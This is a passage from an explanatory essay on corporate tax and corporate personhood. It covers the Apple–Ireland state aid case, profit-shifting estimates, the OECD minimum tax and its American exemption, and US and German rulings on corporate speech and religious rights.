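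In 2011 the sales company recorded profits of about €16 billion. Ireland treated only around €50 million of that as taxable, and the company paid less than €10 million in tax. The Commission put the tax rate on the company's profits at about 0.05% that year and 0.005% in 2014. At Ireland's ordinary rate of 12.5%, the tax on the full 2011 profit would have been about €2 billion.

The Commission can't set national tax rates, but it enforces the European Union's ban on state aid, which stops governments from giving selected firms an unfair advantage. In August 2016 it decided that the rulings had given such an advantage, and ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion for 2003 to 2014, plus interest. It argued that the profits must belong to the branches, because a head office without staff could not have managed the licences. It also noted that the board minutes it had seen recorded no discussion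 of the licences.

Ireland and Apple both challenged the decision, even though Ireland stood to receive €13 billion from it. In 2020 the EU's General Court agreed with them. Tax Journal's *Apple* explains that the Commission had assigned the profits to the branches by elimination, without showing that the branches had managed the intellectual property. Apple's executives in California made the important decisions.

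The Court of Justice reversed this on 10 September 2024 and gave final judgment for the Commission. Irish law required a comparison between each branch and the rest of the same company, particularly its head office, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tax rulings* (2024). Work done by another company in the group, such as the American parent, did not count. Loyens & Loeff's *CJEU rules against Apple in landmark State aid case* explains that Apple and Ireland could have tried to show that Apple Inc.'s employees had acted on behalf of the Irish companies, but should have produced the proof during the Commission's investigation. The Commission was also entitled to treat what the minutes left out as evidence. Ireland prepared to collect about €14.1 billion, including interest, from an account where the money was already held, according to *Your Homework Will Be Graded*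 (Anderson, Baeten and colleagues, 2024).

The General Court's economic point was reasonable, because a distribution branch in Cork probably did not create most of the value of the iPhone. But Apple's own contracts had given the profits to the Irish companies. If the work in California had earned them, Apple Inc. should presumably have charged the Irish companies much more for it and paid American tax on the income. The Commission said in 2016 that Ireland's claim would shrink if the American authorities required this. The United States did eventually tax the profits. After Congress imposed a one-time tax on accumulated foreign profits in 2017, Apple said it expected to pay about $38 billion.

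The judgment is narrow, despite the large sum involved. Eubelius' *The Apple judgment* (2024) stresses that EU countries remain free to define taxable income, and that Ireland lost because its rulings had misapplied Irish law. The Commission had lost similar cases over Fiat and Amazon in the previous two years. It also had no power under the state aid rules to object to Apple's decision to record its European sales in Ireland.

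### How much of this depends on personhood

The royalty saves tax only if three conditions hold. Harbor North and Harbor Brands must be able to contract with each other, the high-tax country must let Harbor North deduct the royalty, and no other country can tax the $50 million heavily. The two companies can contract with each other because each is a separate legal person, while the other two conditions depend on tax law.

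The tax saving depends on the law respecting a contract between two companies under one owner when their tax is calculated. The parent company's own personhood makes little difference. If Nora owned both subsidiaries directly, the royalty would still cut Harbor North's tax from $15 million to $2.5 million. The country where she lived might tax her on Harbor Brands' profit, but a parent company's home country could do the same.

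*Taxation of Corporate Income When Derived*, a chapter on corporate tax systems, explains that a tax law may "ignore the separate legal personality of the corporation" for its own purposes. A tax law may also treat something that is not a legal person as a separate entity. The League's committee did this with bank branches. One part of a firm normally couldn't charge another part interest for tax purposes, so the committee adopted what Carroll called a legal fiction that each branch was separate.

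Apple split profit between the branch and the head office inside a single legal person, so it didn't need another company for the step that Ireland's rulings approved. American rules in force since 1997 had also allowed the group to ignore many of its foreign subsidiaries for American tax purposes. US Senate investigators found in 2013 that sales between those subsidiaries were therefore ignored too, which let Apple avoid the tax that Congress had imposed on such income. In the Court of Justice, however, the separateness of Apple Inc. and its subsidiaries helped the Commission win.

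### American states that combine a group's income

American states have their own corporate taxes, so groups can also shift profit from one state to another. In the 1980s the retailer Toys "R" Us put its trademarks into a Delaware subsidiary, Geoffrey, Inc. The retailer's shops in other states paid Geoffrey a royalty of 1% of their sales and deducted it from their taxable profit. Delaware did not tax the royalties. In 1990 Geoffrey had an income of $55 million and no full-time employees, and it paid no income tax to any state. South Carolina's supreme court ruled in 1993 that the state could tax Geoffrey directly on the royalties from shops there.

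States can also make such a royalty irrelevant through combined reporting. *Approaches to Taxing Business Income* (1984) recounts that the states began with separate accounting and that many turned to formulary apportionment in the 1920s. But a state that applies its formula to one company at a time still starts from a profit that the royalty has reduced. Under combined reporting, the state first adds up the profits of all the group's companies that run one business together, ignoring payments between them, and then applies its formula.

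Suppose the country where Harbor North operates adopted combined reporting, with a formula that gives equal weight to sales, payroll and physical property. Harbor North's profit of $10 million and Harbor Brands' $50 million add up to $60 million, and a different royalty would not change that total. If the country has all of the group's sales, 98% of its payroll and 90% of its property, its share of the combined profit is the average of the three, or 96%.

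| How the country taxes the group | Taxable profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts, accepting the $50 million royalty | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Separate accounts, cutting the royalty to $20 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Combined report, whatever the royalty | $57.6 million | $14.4 million |

Both companies remain legal persons. Harbor Brands still owns the name and can sue a rival that copies it, and a miller whom Harbor North hasn't paid still can't collect from Harbor Brands. Combined reporting changes only how taxable profit is calculated. Cooper and Gordon (1998), in *Taxation of Legal Persons and their Owners*, call the separate legal person "simply inappropriate in a tax context", but combined reporting supports a more limited criticism, that a company's own accounts may be a poor measure of what it earned. Having a company to send the tax bill to is still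 useful.

California's supreme court approved the method in 1947 for a chain of shoe shops with separate subsidiaries in different states. It saw no reason to treat the chain differently from a single company with shops in the same places. In *Container Corporation v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983), the US Supreme Court allowed California to extend the method to an American packaging company's foreign subsidiaries. The Court thought that separate accounts often missed the value that parts of one business pass to each other without putting a price on it.

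Foreign governments and companies objected strongly, and California soon let groups leave out most of their foreign companies. More than half of the states with a corporate income tax now require combined reporting, but they usually limit it to the United States, a limit known as the water's edge. A state with this rule would include Geoffrey in Delaware but often leave out Harbor Brands in its zero-tax country.

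Extending the method worldwide would require countries to agree on a formula, which was already an obstacle in the 1930s. If one country divides profit by sales and another by payroll, a group that sells everything in the first and employs everyone in the second will owe tax on all its profit in both countries, while a group with the opposite arrangement will owe nothing in either. American states have conflicting formulas too, but they share a Congress and a Supreme Court that can limit the damage. Countries would also have to renegotiate thousands of tax treaties, and those that gain from separate accounting have little reason to agree.

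## How much tax firms avoid, and the reforms since 2013

No company reports how much profit it has shifted, so economists have to infer the amount from figures it does report. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) compared foreign-owned firms with local ones and found that, in low-tax countries, the foreign-owned firms were roughly ten times as profitable.

### Profits per dollar of wages

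*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, illustrates the method with Ireland. In 2015 local firms there made about 50 cents of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while foreign-owned firms made about $8. In countries with ordinary tax rates, foreign-owned firms were slightly less profitable than local ones, so the gap in Ireland does not arise simply because foreign-owned firms are better businesses. Nor does it arise simply because tax havens are good places to do business, since local firms are about as profitable in havens as elsewhere, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *The missing profits of nations*.

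The method assumes that without profit shifting, foreign-owned firms in a haven would make the same profit per dollar of wages as local firms. Suppose the foreign-owned firms pay $10 billion in wages and report $80 billion in profit, while local firms earn 50 cents of profit per dollar of wages. At the local rate, the foreign-owned firms would have earned $5 billion, so the method counts the other $75 billion as shifted. The estimated total across all havens was $616 billion for 2015, or 36% of the profits that multinationals reported outside their home countries.

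The researchers checked whether differences in equipment, industry or research spending could explain the gap between companies like Apple's Irish subsidiaries and local firms like an Irish dairy, and found that they couldn't. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argued that the American data behind many estimates of profit shifting can count the same profit twice. If an Irish company earns $100 and a Dutch company in the same group owns it, some statistics record the $100 in Ireland and again in the Netherlands as income from shares, so a researcher who adds them up finds $200. Gidron and colleagues answer that they use national accounts and statistics on foreign affiliates, which don't count profits twice.

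The best support for the estimate comes from separate data on payments between countries. In 2015 the royalties, interest and management fees flowing into tax havens exceeded normal levels by $649 billion, close to the $616 billion of unexplained profit. In *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide*, Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2021) estimated from other data that multinationals shifted more than $850 billion in profit in 2017. They also found that poorer countries lose a larger share of their total tax revenue.

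The researchers count a country as a haven only if its effective tax rate is below 15% and its foreign-owned firms are unusually profitable, so they partly chose the havens for the pattern they were measuring. This weakness is a reason not to treat the total as precise, but it can't change the conclusion that firms shift profit on a large scale, because the gap in Ireland is so large.

### The newest estimates

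In 2023 multinationals shifted about $1,038 billion in profits to tax havens, according to Gidron and colleagues. Ireland received the most, $184 billion, followed by the Netherlands and Singapore. The total was much higher than in 2015, but foreign profits had grown even faster, so the share of foreign profits shifted to havens fell from 36% to 34%. *Global Profit Shifting, 1975-2019* (Wier and Zucman, 2022), which used an earlier version of the series, found no decline in this share.

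American companies account for the whole fall. They shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41% in 2023, while the share for companies from other countries rose from 27% to 31%. A lower American tax rate and a new minimum tax on foreign profits took effect in 2018. The timing suggests that these changes reduced profit shifting, though the researchers warn that they can't yet show that the changes were the cause.

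Governments lost about 7.6% of their corporate tax revenue to profit shifting in 2023. The United States lost 7%, down from 17% in 2017. Britain, which had raised its tax rate, lost 23%.

Worldwide, the average tax on corporate profits fell from 27% in 1967 to 20% in 2023. Without profit shifting, governments would have collected about 8% more in 2023, and the average rate would have been about 21.6%. On that arithmetic, shifting explains less than a quarter of the fall. Most of the rest presumably comes from lower tax rates and larger deductions.

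Corporate tax revenue has nevertheless held up. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, coordinates international tax rules. Its *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that corporate tax rose as a share of all tax revenue in 2022 and stayed high in 2023. Governments have been taking a smaller share of profits, but profits have grown from 14% to 20% of global income since 1975.

### Low tax on American profits

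In 2025, 706 large American companies made $1.88 trillion in profits and paid 10.4% of that in federal tax. ITEP, a progressive think tank, calculates that they paid $198 billion less than they would have at the full 21% rate. Tesla, Disney, United Airlines and 111 others paid nothing. The technology companies matter much more for federal revenue because their profits are so large.

| | American profit in 2025 | Federal tax rate paid | Tax below the 21% rate |
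|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% | $19.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% | $18.7 billion |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% | $17.5 billion |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% | $13.9 billion |

These figures come from ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance*. The four companies earned about 22% of the profits of all 706 companies and received about 35% of the tax reductions.

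ITEP's *Interactive* puts comparable rates at 26.5% in 1988, after Congress had closed many loopholes, and 11.3% in 2018. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found a similar fall in the average rate for large profitable corporations, from 16% in 2014 to 9% in 2018, according to EconoFact. About a third of them owed no federal tax in 2018.

The government's corporate tax receipts also fell by about 15% in the year to September 2026, to $381 billion, even though profits reached a record, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tesla and 113 other companies paid no current federal income tax*. The CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026) attributed a 26% fall in receipts in the first quarter of that fiscal year to the larger deductions for investment in the 2025 tax act.

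ITEP's tax rates don't capture profit shifting abroad, because ITEP divides American tax by American profit, and profit that a company has moved to Ireland appears in neither number. If a company shifted half of its American earnings abroad and paid 21% on the profit it still reported in America, ITEP would show it paying the full rate.

### What Congress allowed

Large companies must now explain in more detail in their accounts why they paid less than the full tax rate. *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) adds up the tax reductions reported by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla, which together paid 4.9% of their American profits in tax in 2025.

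| Reason | Tax saved in 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Deducting equipment early | $15.3 billion | 29% |
| Deducting research costs early | $13.8 billion | 26% |
| Stock options | $9.7 billion | 19% |
| Research credit | $8.8 billion | 17% |
| Lower rate on some export income | $4.5 billion | 9% |
| Losses from earlier years | $0.2 billion | less than 1% |

Congress chose all of these ways to measure or tax profit, and nearly all would remain if corporate personhood ended. If Nora and Piet owned their bakery directly, they could still deduct the cost of an oven early. Only the lower rate on export income has much to do with profit shifting. Congress created it in 2017 partly to persuade companies to keep their patents in the United States, so some of its cost comes from competing with tax havens.

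Michel objects in *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?* that ITEP compares taxes with the wrong kind of profit. He imagines a firm that earns $10 million and spends it all on a machine. Its accounts spread the cost over ten years, so they show a $9 million profit in the first year. Tax law lets the firm deduct the full $10 million at once, so it owes no tax that year. ITEP would report a tax rate of zero on $9 million of profit, although the firm has spent everything it earned and will have no deductions left for that machine in later years.

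He is right that a low rate in one year can mean a higher one later, but the delay can last a long time. If the firm buys a $10 million machine every year, by the tenth year it will also be deducting $10 million a year in its accounts, and the gap will close. By then it will have put off $9.45 million of tax, which it needn't pay until it buys less equipment. Wamhoff and Gardner compare this to an interest-free loan. The gap stays open as long as investment keeps growing, as it has at companies building data centers for AI. At Microsoft, early deductions for equipment accounted for $12 billion of the $18.7 billion in the first table.

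The saving from research costs is partly a one-off, because some of the low tax in 2025 makes up for higher tax in the three years before. From 2022 companies had to spread these deductions over at least five years. The 2025 act ended that rule for research done in the United States and let companies take their delayed deductions.

Stock options are a weaker example of tax avoidance. Suppose a company gives an engineer an option that it values at $10 in its accounts, and she later makes $100 from it. She owes up to $37 in tax on the $100, and the company deducts the $100 as pay, saving $21 in tax. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy counts the saving on the $90 that never appeared in the accounts as a tax break. But the employee pays tax on the amount the company deducts, just as she would on a salary.

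Michel's objection doesn't apply to the research credit or the lower rate on export income, which reduce tax permanently. These two account for about a quarter of the savings in the second table, and timing differences account for a little more than half. So ITEP's figures overstate how much tax these companies will avoid in the long run, but some of the tax they saved will never be due.

Past losses probably matter more across the economy than they did for these four companies. The earlier list in *At Least 88 Profitable U.S. Corporations Paid Zero Federal Income Tax* (Gardner and Marasini, 2026) excludes some companies that had relied overwhelmingly on past losses. A firm that loses $50 million one year and makes $50 million the next has made no profit over the two years, so it would be odd to tax it on the second year alone.

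Profit shifting cost the United States 7% of its corporate tax in 2023, or around $30 billion. The gap between tax at the full rate and what the 706 companies paid in 2025 was more than six times as large. This comparison is rough because the years and methods differ, and part of the larger sum has only been deferred. Still, for anyone who wants large American companies to pay more tax at home, the deductions and credits that Congress gives them are a bigger concern than profit shifting. In Britain, profit shifting is a much larger part of the problem.

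### What counts as a fair share

In a Gallup poll that ITEP cites, 70% of Americans said companies pay too little tax and 7% said they pay too much. Those who said too little may still disagree about what companies owe.

ITEP compares a company's tax bill with the official rate applied to the profit it reports to investors. By that standard, Microsoft should have paid about $21 billion in 2025 instead of $2.4 billion. Michel answers that companies using these tax breaks are doing what Congress intended. That is a good defense of the companies, but it doesn't show whether Congress was right. He also thinks the correct corporate tax rate is zero, because workers, shareholders and customers bear the tax, and the government could tax people directly with less economic damage.

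The baker could complain about unequal treatment without deciding what the right tax rate is. Her company pays close to 21% because it does no research, exports nothing and hasn't bought an oven in six years.

Other people care mainly about where a company pays. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* describes a fair share as one that companies pay in the countries where they operate. On this view, Exxon can fairly pay tax to the United Arab Emirates, where it produces some of its oil. It is harder to defend Exxon paying the Emirates five times as much as the United States, where it produces much more. Thomson Reuters takes that comparison from a campaign group. The case of H&R Block, an American tax preparation firm, looks worse. According to ITEP's *Corporate Taxes*, it attributes a third of its worldwide profit to Ireland, where it has 15 employees and offers no tax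 services.

The international reforms since 2013 are mostly about this last complaint. They wouldn't have stopped Microsoft from deducting its data centers.

### Reports on the whole group

In 2013 the G20, a forum of large economies, backed an OECD project on "base erosion and profit shifting" (BEPS), which produced fifteen measures in 2015. Some closed gaps between countries' tax rules, but according to Gidron and colleagues, the project mainly tried to enforce the arm's-length rule more strictly. They say tougher enforcement seems mainly to have created more work for tax professionals.

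One of the fifteen measures requires groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million to give tax offices more than separate accounts. They must also report their profit, tax, staff and assets for each country where they operate. If the Harbor Bread group had to file such a report, the line for the zero-tax country would show $50 million of profit and no employees. An official in Harbor North's country could see from this that the royalty deserved an audit. She would still have to argue about the correct royalty, because the report doesn't give her country any new right to tax Harbor Brands.

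The reports are now routine, though most are confidential. The OECD publishes only anonymous totals, which researchers use to estimate lost tax, as the Tax Justice Network does in *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026). The European Union requires large groups to publish some of their figures, which is how H&R Block's Irish profits became known. American accounting rules now require more detail about the taxes companies pay in each country. The FACT Coalition's *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026) finds that major American companies often pay more tax abroad than at home.

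### The 15% minimum tax

By 2019 the OECD openly doubted the arm's-length rule and said that new solutions would have to "depart from the separate entity principle". In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% in every country where they report a profit. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began to apply the minimum in 2024. The minimum covers groups above the same €750 million threshold.

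The calculation puts together all of a group's companies in one country. If their combined tax is below 15% of their profit, someone collects the difference, called a top-up tax. Three countries can have a claim, in this order:

1. The low-tax country can charge the top-up itself.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can charge the parent.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can charge its companies there.

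The second and third rules look through the corporate form by taxing one company because another has paid too little tax, though both remain separate legal persons.

Suppose the Harbor Bread group is large enough for the rules to apply and has a French parent. Harbor North still pays its $50 million royalty and owes $2.5 million in tax on the remaining $10 million. Harbor Brands owes no ordinary tax on the $50 million, so the top-up is 15% of that, or $7.5 million. The rules exempt a modest return on staff and physical assets, but Harbor Brands has neither. The group now pays $10 million in tax. Without the royalty it would have paid $15 million, so the royalty saves it $5 million instead of $12.5 million.

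Harbor North's country usually gains nothing, though. The $7.5 million goes to the zero-tax country if it charges its own top-up, and otherwise to France, so a minimum tax can even reward a haven. The tax makes profit shifting less attractive to the group, but it doesn't return the profit to the country where the group sold the bread.

### The American exemption

The United States never adopted the international minimum tax. It already had its own minimum tax on foreign profits, and Republicans objected to other countries charging American groups more. The G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exempt groups with American parents from the second and third rules, on the grounds that American law was strict enough, according to Mayer Brown (2026). On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and territories had accepted the deal. Any country with suitable taxes can apply for the same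 exemption, but RSM notes that only the United States qualified at the time.

The exemption applies to financial years beginning in 2026 or later. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains that, in return, countries confirmed that a low-tax country's own top-up tax takes priority, and American groups still have to pay it. The package also treats tax incentives for real local activity more leniently and, according to Regfollower, provides for a later review of whether the arrangement keeps competition fair.

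Harbor Bread's parent is a Delaware corporation, so the exemption would apply to it. The American minimum is now about 12.6%, with a credit for 90% of foreign taxes. It usually pools a group's profits from all foreign countries, so the 25% tax that Harbor North pays reduces the American tax on Harbor Brands' untaxed profit. The minimum on their combined profit of $60 million is $7.56 million before the credit. The credit is 90% of Harbor North's $2.5 million in tax, or $2.25 million, so the group owes the United States $5.31 million. It pays about $7.8 million in total, compared with $10 million under a French parent.

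If the zero-tax country charges its own 15% top-up, the American group pays $10 million as well, and the United States gets nothing. But the exemption weakens the first rule too, because a haven that charges the top-up now becomes more expensive for American groups. Without the exemption, they would have to pay the top-up elsewhere anyway.

It is too early to know how much the exemption matters, because the data end just before the international minimum began. American companies still shifted a larger share of their foreign profits than others did in 2023, which weakens the case for exempting them. But their share was also the only one that had fallen since 2018, under American rules. In *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, Clausing proposes strengthening the American rules and bringing them closer to the international effort.

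The United States also has a domestic minimum tax, which Congress passed in 2022. It is 15% of the profit a company reports to investors, and it applies to companies whose profits average more than $1 billion a year. The accounts given to investors normally cover the whole corporate group, so a royalty that one company in the group pays another largely cancels out. But Congress let companies keep their early deductions for equipment, which were the largest item for the four technology companies. Wamhoff and Gardner found no sign that the tax had affected the four companies in 2025. Meta said the minimum tax would cancel about $16 billion of its savings from the 2025 act. The Treasury then proposed an exception for past research costs that might restore most of that money.

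Five rules now apply to Harbor Brands' $50 million: separate accounting, correction of the royalty, an international minimum tax meant to make up for weak corrections, an exemption from that minimum, and an American minimum tax that applies instead. This is an example of legal debt, since each rule was added because an earlier one didn't work well enough. The debt comes from taxing each company on its own accounts rather than from corporate personhood itself.

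### Dividing the profit by formula

Under formulary apportionment, the royalty would not affect the tax. Using the earlier formula of sales, payroll and property, Harbor North's country would collect $14.4 million. If the formula counted only sales, all of which are in that country, the country would tax the whole $60 million and collect $15 million.

| Rule | Harbor North's country collects | Other countries collect | The group pays |
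|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts, royalty accepted | $2.5 million | $0 | $2.5 million |
| 15% top-up, French parent | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $10.0 million |
| American minimum, no local top-up | $2.5 million | $5.3 million | $7.8 million |
| Formula of sales, payroll and property | $14.4 million | $0 | $14.4 million |
| Formula of sales only | $15.0 million | $0 | $15.0 million |

A group can respond to a formula by moving whatever the formula counts. Under the three-part version, moving another 30% of the payroll to the zero-tax country would cut the tax by $1.5 million. Harbor North's country would then lose jobs as well as revenue, whereas the royalty moved profits only on paper. Customers are much harder to move, which is the main argument for counting only sales. But counting only sales would give very little revenue to countries that make goods for export and buy few of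 them, as many poorer countries do.

The European Commission proposed a formula for the European Union in 2011, but the member countries never agreed on it. The OECD's 2021 deal included a smaller version, which would divide part of the largest groups' profits among the countries where their customers live, but it has not taken effect. According to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, the participating countries have asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work.

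Many developing countries would rather negotiate at the United Nations, where they have more votes, and often feel they had too little say in the OECD's rules. Substantive talks on a UN tax convention began in 2025, and the United States walked out that February. As of late 2026, countries have no text to sign; negotiators are due to deliver one in 2027. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments want the convention to require its members to renegotiate tax treaties that conflict with it. Without that requirement, the thousands of existing treaties would keep separate accounting in place even among countries that had agreed to replace it.

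## Corporate speech, religion and the efforts to end corporate personhood since 1978

Congress can pass a law to change how it taxes corporations. It has much less power over their constitutional rights, because those come from the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. Since the 1970s, the most disputed of these rights has been the right to spend money on politics.

### Bellotti and the value of speech

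In 1976 Massachusetts voters rejected a proposal to allow a graduated income tax, which would have charged higher rates on higher incomes. Two banks and three companies, including Gillette, had wanted to buy advertisements against it, but state law made it a crime for them to spend money on a ballot question unless the question materially affected their business. The law also declared that a question about taxing individuals never did.

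The companies won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). The state's highest court had asked what First Amendment rights a corporation has, and had decided that it could speak only when its own business or property was at stake. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, said the state court should have asked whether Massachusetts was restricting speech that the amendment protects. He concluded that it was, because the advertisements were about how to vote. He wrote that the worth of such speech to the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source".

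This argument requires very little theory of the corporation. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" without specifying who is speaking. The Fourteenth Amendment, which applies this rule to the states, does protect "persons", but Powell addressed that in a footnote citing *Santa Clara*.

Justice Byron White, writing for three of the dissenters, answered that states give companies limited liability and perpetual life so they can make money, and may stop them from using that money to dominate politics. "The State need not permit its own creation to consume it," he wrote. He also thought shareholders shouldn't have to pay for political views they oppose. Powell replied that the law was a poor way to protect shareholders, because it applied even if they all agreed with the advertisement and still let companies lobby legislators.

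Justice William Rehnquist, one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote a separate dissent. He started from the concession theory in *Dartmouth College*, which holds that a corporation has only the properties its charter confers or its existence requires. A company has to own property to do business, but he saw no need for it to take part in politics. Supporters of the Hawaii and Montana laws of 2026 rely on much the same argument.

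### Citizens United and the people behind the firm

*Bellotti* was about ballot questions, and Powell left open whether elections for office were different, since a company's support could leave a candidate owing it favors. In 2008 a conservative nonprofit corporation called Citizens United wanted to offer cable viewers a film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was running for president. A 2002 federal law banned corporations and unions from using their own money to pay for broadcasts that named a candidate in the 30 days before a primary. They could pay for these broadcasts only through a political action committee (PAC), a separate fund that collects donations from people connected with the organization.

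At the first hearing, a government lawyer conceded that Congress could in principle apply the same kind of ban to a book. The Court ordered a second hearing and struck down the ban five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy repeated Powell's point that the government can't restrict political speech because of who is speaking. He added that corporations are "associations of citizens", and that a PAC, with its own paperwork and donors, was no substitute for letting corporations speak for themselves. Most newspapers belonged to corporations too, and only an exemption that Congress could repeal protected them from the ban.

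Kennedy based his argument on the speech itself and on the people behind the company. He never argued that a company has a right to free speech because it is a person, so the popular complaint that the Court declared corporations to be people misdescribes his reasoning. The decision was also narrower than its reputation suggests, since it left in place the ban on companies giving money directly to federal candidates, and eight justices upheld rules requiring groups to disclose their spending.

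Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting for four justices, accepted that the First Amendment covers corporate speech but argued that the law often treats speakers differently. For example, Congress can restrict the political activity of civil servants, and it bans foreigners from spending money on American elections. A foreigner's advertisement might inform voters as well as anyone's, so Powell's argument must be incomplete. Two years later the Court affirmed the ban on foreign spending without an opinion.

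Stevens also asked who is speaking when a business corporation buys a political advertisement. It is hardly the shareholders, who may own their shares through a pension fund and not know the advertisement exists. This is a serious problem for Kennedy's argument, because his phrase describes the nonprofit Citizens United better than it describes a large listed company.

But the New York Times Company is a large listed company too, so a rule that denied free speech to companies with scattered shareholders would also need an exception for the press.

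### Hobby Lobby and the owners' religion

The Green family owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with about 13,000 employees. Federal rules required its health insurance to cover twenty kinds of contraception, and the Greens believed four of them could end a life after conception. Leaving out those four would have cost the company $100 a day for each employee, or about $475 million a year.

A 1993 statute bars the government from substantially burdening "a person's exercise of religion" unless it has a compelling reason and no less burdensome way to achieve its aim. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the company. The word "person" did matter here, because Congress had put it in the statute and the U.S. Code's default definition includes corporations. Justice Samuel Alito called a corporation "simply a form of organization used by human beings to achieve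 desired ends" and said that its rights exist to protect those human beings. He didn't suggest that Hobby Lobby had a faith of its own. The ruling covered only closely held companies, which have few owners.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that the Greens had chosen to separate themselves from the company and its debts. She asked why the separation should hold "only when it serves the interest of those who control the corporation". Unlike the Greens, Uly Thompson failed when he asked the tax authorities to disregard the separation between him and his one-man company. Still, Congress can treat a company as separate from its owners for one purpose and not another, as it does with S corporations. It can also amend the 1993 statute if it thinks the Court misread it.

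### Derivative rights

Margaret Blair and Elizabeth Pollman argued in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights* (2015) that the Court has usually given a corporation a right to protect the people associated with it, so the corporation's right derives from theirs. The table applies this idea to the main protections.

| Protection | Do US corporations have it? | Does the derivative account explain this? |
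|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Yes, but they can't give money to federal candidates | Well for membership groups, poorly for listed companies |
| Equal protection | Yes | Yes, since an unfair tax on a company costs its shareholders money |
| Freedom from unreasonable searches | Yes, but less than a home has | Yes, since people work there and keep papers there |
| Silence to avoid self-incrimination | No | Only partly |
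| "Personal privacy" under federal records law | No, after *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) | It doesn't apply, because the case turned on a statute's wording |
| Religious exercise | By statute, if closely held | Yes |
| Voting for public office | No constitutional right | Yes, since the people behind the company already vote |

Voting shows why the people behind a company sometimes need no extra protection. A few Delaware towns have let companies that own local property vote in town elections. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, one man cast 31 votes through 31 companies.

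The law on self-incrimination is harder to explain. Randy Braswell owned and ran two small companies in Mississippi. When prosecutors demanded the companies' records, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. If corporate rights exist to protect the people behind the company, he had a very good case, but the Supreme Court ruled against him five to four in 1988. The majority worried that prosecutors would otherwise find it very hard to investigate white-collar crime, the same reason the Court had given in *Hale v. Henkel*.

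The account also fits *Bellotti* badly, because Powell was mostly concerned with the people who would hear the advertisements. Blair and Pollman accept that the Court has strayed from the derivative approach and think it should ask whether a particular company really represents an identifiable group of people. Their theory therefore explains the older cases better than the recent ones, where it serves more as a criticism.

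### The German clause

Article 19(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, extends basic rights to domestic legal persons so far as the nature of each right permits. A German company can therefore invoke the rights to property, to carry on a trade and to express opinions, but it can't invoke human dignity or the protection of marriage. The Federal Constitutional Court has also refused companies the privilege against self-incrimination, because it regards that privilege as part of human dignity.

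German judges reach results close to the American ones by asking what the right is for, without arguing over whether a company is a person. The clause doesn't settle the hard cases, though, and German companies may still donate to political parties. In 1992 the court stopped companies from deducting these donations from their taxable profit. It reasoned that the people behind a company could already deduct their own donations, and that the company's deduction gave them a second subsidized chance to influence politics.

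The clause also applies only to "domestic" legal persons. The court has extended it to companies from elsewhere in the European Union, but in 2018 it held that the American law firm Jones Day had no standing to complain about prosecutors' search of its Munich office during the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

### Why the amendment stalled

Opponents of *Citizens United* first tried to change the Constitution. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block one. In 2012 Montana's voters approved, by about three to one, a measure calling for an amendment, but no amendment followed. In 2014 the Senate considered an amendment that would have let Congress and the states limit election spending and ban it for corporations. A motion to end debate won 54 votes to 42, six short of the 60 it needed, with no Republican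 support. Furshong (2026), in *Montanans push back against corporate money*, judges that neither an amendment nor a reversal by the Court is imminent.

A broader proposal, the We the People Amendment, would reserve constitutional rights for natural persons. Critics object that newspapers, unions and civil rights groups would lose those rights along with oil companies. The NAACP, for example, a Black civil rights organization, was a nonprofit corporation when Alabama demanded its membership lists in 1956. It refused, and a state judge fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the NAACP in 1958 and let it assert its members' rights, because members who sued for themselves would have had to reveal their names.

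Supporters of the amendment can reply that journalists and members would keep their own rights, and that legislatures could protect organizations by statute. These protections would do little for a group whose legislature is hostile to it, as Alabama's was. Read literally, the amendment would also let a state take a company's land without compensation. The 2014 version avoided most of these problems by covering only election money and adding a clause to protect the press, but it failed too. Corporate rights have lasted partly because many different groups depend on them and the Constitution is hard to amend.

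### Withdrawing the power to spend

Tom Moore wants states to rewrite the list of powers they give to corporations, which he described to Osmonbekov as redefinition rather than regulation. His plan doesn't require Congress to act or the Court to change its mind. Hawaii was the first state to try it. Governor Josh Green signed Act 11 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 unless a court blocks it, according to Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026). Under the act, the powers of corporations, partnerships and similar entities don't include spending money to influence candidate elections or ballot measures. The rule covers companies from other states but exempts news and commentary. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, which opposes the law, warns in *Act 11* that the penalties go as far as forced dissolution.

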